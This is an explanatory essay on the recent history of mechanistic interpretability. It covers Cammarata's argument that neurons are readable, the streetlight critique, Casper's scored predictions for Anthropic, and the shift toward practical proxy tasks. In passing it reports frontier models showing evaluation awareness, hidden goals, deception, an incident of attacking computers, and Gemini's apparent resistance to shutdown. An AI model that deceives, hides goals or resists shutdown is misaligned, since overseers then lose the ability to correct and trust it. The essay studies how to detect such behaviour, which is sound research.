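Small networks can therefore be hard to explain. The network that learned modular addition had more neurons (512) than this one has weights, yet researchers explained it much more successfully. One reason is that modular addition has a neat trigonometric solution, which the network had found. Another is that Nanda and colleagues tested whether their formulas could replace parts of the network, but did not have to derive its accuracy from its weights, as ARC requires. By ARC's standard, many famous explanations of toy models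 might also be incomplete.

ARC considers full explanations of such networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining a language model, since language models can easily do the same tasks. Partial explanations of large models can still be useful. ARC hoped to develop algorithms that estimate what a network will do, and described this work as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not interpretability, because people might never be able to read the answer.

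### Cammarata's argument that neurons are readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that large networks may be much easier to read than small ones had suggested. He presented this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which introduced the polysemantic cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, and he now thinks that he and his colleagues misread that neuron. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to separate their meanings.

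He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces share with the fronts of cars. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* mentions V-shaped flames and reports that round shapes reduce its activation. These other cases matter because a V shape predicts which new pictures should activate the neuron, whereas anyone can think of some link between cats and cars. It is less clear how the V shape explains the cat legs that *Zoom In* also reported. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

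Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and says it was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw.

He replaces superposition with what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron picks up related meanings during training. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated. Unlike superposition, recursive generalisation puts concepts together because they are related, even if people don't immediately see how.

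A network short of neurons should combine unrelated concepts if superposition is right, and use broader concepts if Cammarata is right. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. For instance, smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had several neurons for different kinds.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, but with later design improvements that help deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that a network of that size does not have to be confusing, but weaker evidence about what made the original confusing, since the new design could also have reduced superposition. Cammarata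 found more direct evidence of the cause when he retrained the original design and tracked its least readable neurons, which came to respond to neighbouring concepts.

### How Cammarata counted a neuron's jobs

The figures for language models are less certain. In 2023, Cammarata's automated project at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

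The 1.7 and 70 percent figures measure different things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes what appears to be the source of the earlier figure. GPT-4 wrote short explanations of neurons, and for 5,203 of them the explanation captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. A neuron could have one main meaning and still fail that test if its explanation did not predict how strongly it responded. Part of the increase may therefore come from the change in measure.

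Deciding what counts as one job also takes judgement. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and one for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Each has one main job, and its weaker responses are to related things. The number of jobs depends on how many weak responses a researcher includes, and on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. In small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimated that about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when they responded strongly. Counting a neuron's positive and negative ends separately also helps, because a neuron whose ends have different meanings can then count as two clean poles.

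Cammarata gave a rough score mainly because early readers wanted one, and he warned against treating it as precise. He cares more about why several meanings share a neuron than about how many do.

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a favourable essay on his work, gives a made-up example that also shows the risk. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and an observer eventually realises that Italy produces all of them. That could be a real discovery, but a person or language model that tries hard enough can find a common thread in almost any list, so the proposed meaning has to predict new examples.

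### Nanda's objections and the companion paper

Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on 10 November 2026. Cammarata was a coauthor and the whole team was at Goodfire, so this was not an independent replication. They studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. To avoid arguing over whether two texts were about the same thing, they traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output. They then grouped each neuron's activity by the computation it served, and found that most neurons had one role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

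Most of a neuron's influence came from its strongest activations. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations from the model's expert layers, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. But the weaker ones still had some effect, and removing them could disrupt a rare behaviour without changing the average loss much.

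The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested what another model could predict from them. The model distinguished passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That is easier than distinguishing real cases from near misses, such as a V-shaped object from one that is only angular. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from its description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could undo. These tests partly answer the complaint about loose definitions. Tigges and colleagues also agreed that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more moderate position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

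Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder latents do, and had used the neurons to trace circuits. They did not repeat Cammarata's count of meanings, but their result is independent evidence that researchers may not need an autoencoder or transcoder to trace a circuit.

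Nanda objects more broadly that understanding each neuron would not guarantee a complete picture of the model. In an example reported by Hindustan Times, he says a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Even 1,000 neurons can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Tigges and colleagues can trace combinations that occur in the texts they study, but not every possible combination.

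Giving every neuron a single meaning would not remove superposition from the whole network. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a residual stream of only 1,600 numbers, so the directions they write must overlap there.

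## How far the streetlight critique drove the change

The critics complained about small models and tidy tasks in 2022 and 2023. The laboratories moved to production models in 2024, and by the end of 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also turned towards practical goals. The streetlight critique may have caused both moves, but the order of events is also consistent with other explanations. Anthropic already planned to scale up, and the companies had interests of their own. Simpler methods outperformed autoencoders, and frontier models began to behave in ways that worried safety researchers, many of whom thought they had little time left.

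Each explanation, if it were the main one, would lead us to expect something different:

| Possible cause | When groups should have moved | Reasons they should have given | Who should have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streetlight critique | Soon after 2022 and 2023 | Their tasks or models had been too easy | Anyone the critics persuaded |
| The field's own plan | Once a method for superposition worked | Scaling is the next step towards full understanding | Groups with large models and enough computing power |
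| Losses to simpler methods | From late 2024 | Failed experiments | Groups that ran the tests or trusted them |
| New behaviour in frontier models, and short timelines | 2025 and later | Incidents, evaluation awareness, lack of time | Groups with access to frontier models |
| Company incentives | When a company needed publicity or a product | Probably something else | Company teams more than universities |

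Several of these causes could have worked together. Researchers do not always know or admit why they changed their minds, so it is useful to check the reasons they gave against which groups changed direction and when.

### The move to larger models

Anthropic planned this move before Casper and the other critics asked for it. Elhage and colleagues had said in 2021 that they would start with the simplest models and work upwards. When Olah described the route to large models in May 2023, he wrote that essentially all of his ideas were already in earlier papers, though easy to miss. He published the essay because the team's work on basic problems had often obscured its longer-term path to scaling. Casper had begun his series of posts three months earlier, and doubts like his may have prompted Olah to explain the plan.

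The change also came soon after advances in the method. Olah's team regarded superposition as the main obstacle. About seven months after publishing its first detailed autoencoder results, the team moved from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet. Olah then told the *New York Times* that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock", presumably meaning superposition.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved first, and all three had large models and plenty of computing power. Redwood's researchers had applied the word "streetlight" to their own work, but none of the large autoencoder studies came from Redwood. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the critique drove the change, because a small nonprofit could hardly have paid for such a study.

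The case that the critique drove the change is stronger at DeepMind. In 2023, before anyone had scaled up autoencoders, researchers there tried to find a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, they found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This was the kind of test the critics wanted. But researchers had many reasons to wonder whether circuit analysis would work on large models, so their interest does not show that a particular critic had persuaded them.

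### Casper's predictions for Anthropic

Casper did not think that moving to a production model had answered his criticism. On 5 May 2024 he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next autoencoder paper, and on 21 May, when the Claude 3 Sonnet study came out, he scored them in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024). The market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, on the forecasting site Manifold, reproduces the full list:

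| What the paper would do | Probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a latent belong together | 99% | Yes |
| Pick readable latents and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its autoencoder and beat LoRA | 20% | No |
| Show that a model running through its autoencoder does badly on unfamiliar inputs, which might remove unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No |
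| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the autoencoder's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new fault that the training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs without any examples of them | 15% | No |
| Make a model more robust by training it against disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
| Make edits that nobody had chosen by looking at the latents first | 5% | No |

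Casper had separated his first three predictions from the rest. Earlier interpretability papers had already done those three things, and none of the three would show that autoencoders could compete with other methods.

For each prediction with probability p, he added 1 − p if it came true and subtracted p if it did not. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This is the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number he had expected, 3.74. The shortfall is small, since his own probabilities implied about a one in three chance that the paper would do none of the last seven things, assuming the predictions were independent. The list is more informative than the score because it separates showing that latents can influence a model from showing that they do so better than another method.

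Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but said that it still relied on streetlight demonstrations and cherry-picked examples. A commenter suggested that the steering experiments were a practical task, but Casper disagreed. His two objections, which apply to models of any size, were that the researchers had not started from a list of changes they wanted to make and had not compared steering with other ways to change a model.

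Casper also began to suspect "safety washing", meaning that Anthropic's interpretability work might do more for the company's reputation than for safety. He pointed to Anthropic's promotion of the paper, a *New York Times* article that appeared the same day, and a policy memo in which the investment firm a16z wrote of the "black box" problem that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Commenters replied that the false claim was a16z's and that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done. Casper called these points basically fair but thought broad headlines about interpretable features had contributed to the misunderstanding. Another commenter defended the paper by arguing that outsiders could run many of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment.

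A company may also study its own flagship model for publicity, which would give it a reason to favour memorable demonstrations like the Golden Gate Bridge latent. But publicity does not explain why Anthropic had been planning to scale up since 2021.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering with latents could reduce social bias. Anthropic explained the test as a follow-up to its own promising results with latents such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, so the test's date, five months after Casper's post, is only weak evidence that the critics had an effect.

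Casper became more hopeful later that year. He ranked interpretability work in five levels: assertion, basic science, toy or streetlight demonstrations, useful engineering, and a net benefit for safety. He thought researchers had only just reached useful engineering. His best example was a study in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. Nanda had set up a forecasting market on whether autoencoders would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and Casper thought its 63 percent probability was too low. He gave a 60 percent chance that the next paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would use autoencoders to match fine-tuning and unlearning methods at fixing a harmful behaviour.

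The following March, Google DeepMind's team published disappointing results from its test on harmful requests. The Manifold market, which asked whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the original ten things by late May 2025, resolved to "no" after nobody argued that they had. That threshold was demanding because it required at least five of the seven things Casper had thought unlikely. Casper was right about what Anthropic's paper would leave out but too optimistic about what would happen next.

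### The move to practical tasks

The critique more plausibly influenced the choice of which models to study. Google DeepMind's team excluded toy models and GPT-2 small from the settings it recommends for open-ended research, for much the same reason the critics had given. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks nine people for making its points earlier and influencing the team. They include Casper, Potts, and Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

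But Nanda's team had known about the criticism for a long time. In December 2023, Nanda debated the field's usefulness with Greenblatt and Shlegeris in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* According to the sceptical opening statement, current work was very far from useful and did not explain much of models' performance, even after the first good results from autoencoders. Nanda's team then spent most of 2024 on autoencoders. If the argument had been enough to change the team's course, it should have done so before then.

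The team said that its experiments changed its mind. It doubted that it could have reached its conclusion about autoencoders with any confidence without testing them on practical tasks. If probes built on latents had beaten ordinary ones, the team would probably have continued its autoencoder research, even though the critics' arguments would have been the same.

However, losing to a linear probe matters only to researchers who already think that beating one is a fair test. In his talk on the pivot, Nanda said that the work became more productive when the team stopped asking whether it was on track to find a complete, readable breakdown of a model and started asking what it could do with the technique. The team had therefore changed its question before it had the experimental results. Nanda had asked for "fair baselines" in his 2024 list of open problems for Gemma Scope, and Casper had been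 making the same demand since early 2023. Machine learning researchers routinely compare methods with baselines, so Nanda did not need a critic to suggest it. The critics most likely helped make the test seem necessary, and the results then determined what the team did.

New behaviour in frontier models explains the timing of Google DeepMind's shift less well than the team's favourite example suggests. Nanda began his talk with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stressed that nobody could have studied such behaviour a year earlier because models were not capable enough. But Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The team had already lowered the priority of autoencoder research in March, and by the time Wiblin interviewed him in July, Nanda had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". The team says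 its view came from many projects and did not depend on the Sonnet 4.5 work. The new behaviour gave the researchers better problems to work on, and their belief that powerful AI might arrive soon made those problems more urgent.

At Anthropic, new model behaviour explains much more of the change. In December 2026, its interpretability team described how its priorities had changed, nearly four years after Casper's first posts and well over a year after the main results in which baselines beat autoencoders. The developments that Lindsey listed include models that do more of their thinking without writing it down and real incidents that investigators had to explain, neither of which concerns the weaknesses of toy models or autoencoders.

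Lindsey also mentioned a growing need to explain clearly to the public what had caused such incidents. A company whose model has attacked other people's computers has an interest in explaining why, whether or not the explanation makes the next model safer. Since the same work serves both safety and the company's reputation, the work alone does not show which mattered more to the company.

Google DeepMind's team denied that it had changed course to prove its worth to Google, and said it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. People seldom admit to such pressure, so the behaviour of other groups is better evidence. Researchers outside the large AI companies had also been asking for practical tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, an online guide to making interpretability actionable, says the field lacks anything forcing researchers to check whether their insights are useful, and recommends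 direct comparisons with baselines. Commercial demand does not clearly favour practical measures, because companies also have a commercial reason to want real explanations. Amodei has pointed out that the law sometimes requires them to explain their decisions, which stops them from using opaque models.

OpenAI is the hardest case for several of these accounts to explain. It was a company with frontier models and access to the same published criticism, yet in November 2025 its interpretability researchers went back to small models in pursuit of full understanding. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* accepts that reading a model's written reasoning is immediately useful, but calls relying on it completely brittle because it may stop working. Lindsey's team had the same worry but drew a more practical conclusion. Shared circumstances alone therefore do not explain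 the choice. The groups also differed in how promising they still found the ambitious work, and Google DeepMind's researchers had just had a disappointing year with their version of it.

### Hendrycks's different objection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly when most people "pivot quietly". He also called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, so he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. He thought the field should reflect on its "genius worship culture", meaning its regard for Olah.

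Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had made the argument seven months earlier in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and both authors doubt that anyone could explain the model's behaviour in a paragraph or so. If someone could, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

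They share some complaints with the streetlight critics, including cherry-picked images and the amount of work on small models, and they use the Chinchilla study as an example of how poorly circuit analysis scales. But the two objections call for different remedies. Casper thought researchers were looking in the wrong place and should work on harder, less convenient problems. Hendrycks thinks a bottom-up search will fail wherever researchers look. He recommends representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining each part. He helped develop this approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

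Google DeepMind's reasons for giving up on complete reverse-engineering resemble Hendrycks's argument more closely than Casper's. The team had concluded that much of a network's performance comes from many small, messy rules of thumb, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott say about unusual cases. The simple probes and steering vectors that beat autoencoders also work on broad patterns of activity. But Hendrycks is not among the people the team thanked for influencing it.

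His claim to have foreseen the result is harder to judge. He left the subject out of a list but gave no date or probability. Casper, who did give both in his predictions, expected autoencoders to start winning. The argument from complexity also does not imply that latents would be worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests, since an incomplete set of concepts might still have detected them better.

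The argument is most convincing against the hope of explaining everything a model could do. Olah had offered a reply in 2023, that people can understand a well-organised database even when it has too many entries to remember, and that features might fall into families in the same way. Nobody has yet organised a frontier model's features like this. The argument is much weaker against explaining a single incident. Gemini's weights would fill many disks, but one sentence about conflicting instructions explained most of its apparent resistance to shutdown.

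### Proxy tasks as a new streetlight

The critique also applies to the research that replaced autoencoder work. In his talk, Nanda says his team chooses projects by starting with everything that might help advanced AI go well, then narrowing to what seems essential, what suits interpretability researchers, and finally what the team can study on today's models. The critique applies to that last step because it selects problems by whether they can be studied now.

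This step excludes at least one problem that the team considers extremely important, which is detecting deception in future models that may reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team finds this hard to study productively because it is so unsure what such models will look like. Lindsey observed that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which shows that models are already moving some way in this direction.

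Choosing a task because the result can be measured is still different from choosing it because you expect to succeed. Redwood's researchers picked indirect object identification partly because they expected to find a readable algorithm. Google DeepMind's researchers picked the detection of harmful requests because they could score the answers, and their method lost the comparison. A measurable task can therefore show that a method fails, but it gives less evidence about whether a method that succeeds today will work on a model that nobody has built yet.

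Success on a proxy task is weaker evidence that a method will work on future models when the task also passes many useless methods. Suppose that four methods in ten would work on future models (all these numbers are invented), and that a proxy task passes 90 percent of those four and 60 percent of the other six. On average, 3.6 good methods and 3.6 bad ones pass, so a method that passes has a 50 percent chance of being good, up only slightly from 40 percent before the test. If the task passed only 10 percent of the bad methods, the chance would be 86 percent. Google DeepMind's requirement that success on a proxy task should be convincing rests on the same idea.

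The team generally answers that all proxies are imperfect and that researchers should keep looking for ways theirs could mislead. It accepts that this applies even to work it admires, such as the exercise in which auditors could find a hidden goal by searching the training data. It also suggests making a task artificially harder so that it more closely resembles future problems. For example, to imitate the problem of studying an AI more capable than any human, researchers could show a model's outputs only to a weaker model and not read them themselves.

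The first dangerous systems could still be very different from language models. The team replies that nearly all experimental safety work would then lose much of its value, and that ambitious interpretability would have trouble transferring too. If dangerous systems arrive soon, the team expects them to be fairly similar to current ones. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the choice of proxy tasks depend on a forecast about AI. Someone who expects a longer wait, or a new kind of system, has more reason to work on basic questions whose answers nobody can yet score.

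Another critic fears that measurable work will crowd out the rest. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and interpretability researchers have to compete with people who don't do it. If funding and attention go to whatever improves a metric, research that teaches people something about a model but performs worse than a baseline will stop. The team does count correctly predicting a model's behaviour as a proxy task, so explanatory work can still qualify, but it is uncertain whether researchers under pressure to show results will pursue it.

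### If Cammarata is right about neurons

Cammarata's claim that most neurons in large language models have one main job would change this history if it held up. The critics assumed that early successes made networks look easier to explain than they are. Cammarata thinks the early networks made the task look harder than it is, because ordinary and mostly fixable faults made their neurons unusually hard to read. On that view, the early networks were harder to interpret than large models, even though researchers had studied them because they seemed easier.

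Toy models gave the clearest demonstration of superposition, which was the reason for building autoencoders. If superposition matters less in large models than researchers believed, then the field spent years on a tool for an overestimated problem, partly because of results from toy models. This would confirm the critics' warning that findings from toy models may not carry over to large ones, although the critics had not expected toy models to make the problem look worse than it was.

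Autoencoders would still have done worse than other methods, but those results would count mainly against one tool and less against the hope of understanding a whole network. Google DeepMind would then have had less reason to take its experience with autoencoders as a sign that the ambitious goal was out of reach. Its other reasons would remain, such as components that compensate for one another and models that reason at length and use tools. Readable neurons would also have to beat linear probes on practical tasks before they changed the case for judging methods by their usefulness.

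Reactions to the claim have varied widely. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what might follow if researchers solved interpretability, including switching off the parts of a model that cheat or deceive, but also warns that Cammarata may be wrong about his result or what it means. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work an important advance but says it does not show interpretability will soon be solved. He quotes an observer who noticed that much of the excitement came from people at OpenAI who do not work on interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Gao, thought the result was fine.

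Even a correct list of neurons would depend on the texts researchers used to make it. If a neuron also contributes to harmful behaviour in a situation those texts do not include, its label will not show this. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to Goodfire's results by returning to the original reason for reverse-engineering language models, that they do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in new situations. testingthewaters thinks it reasonable to expect some of the findings to transfer to the leading companies' models, but notes that nobody outside those companies can check, because the designs are secret.
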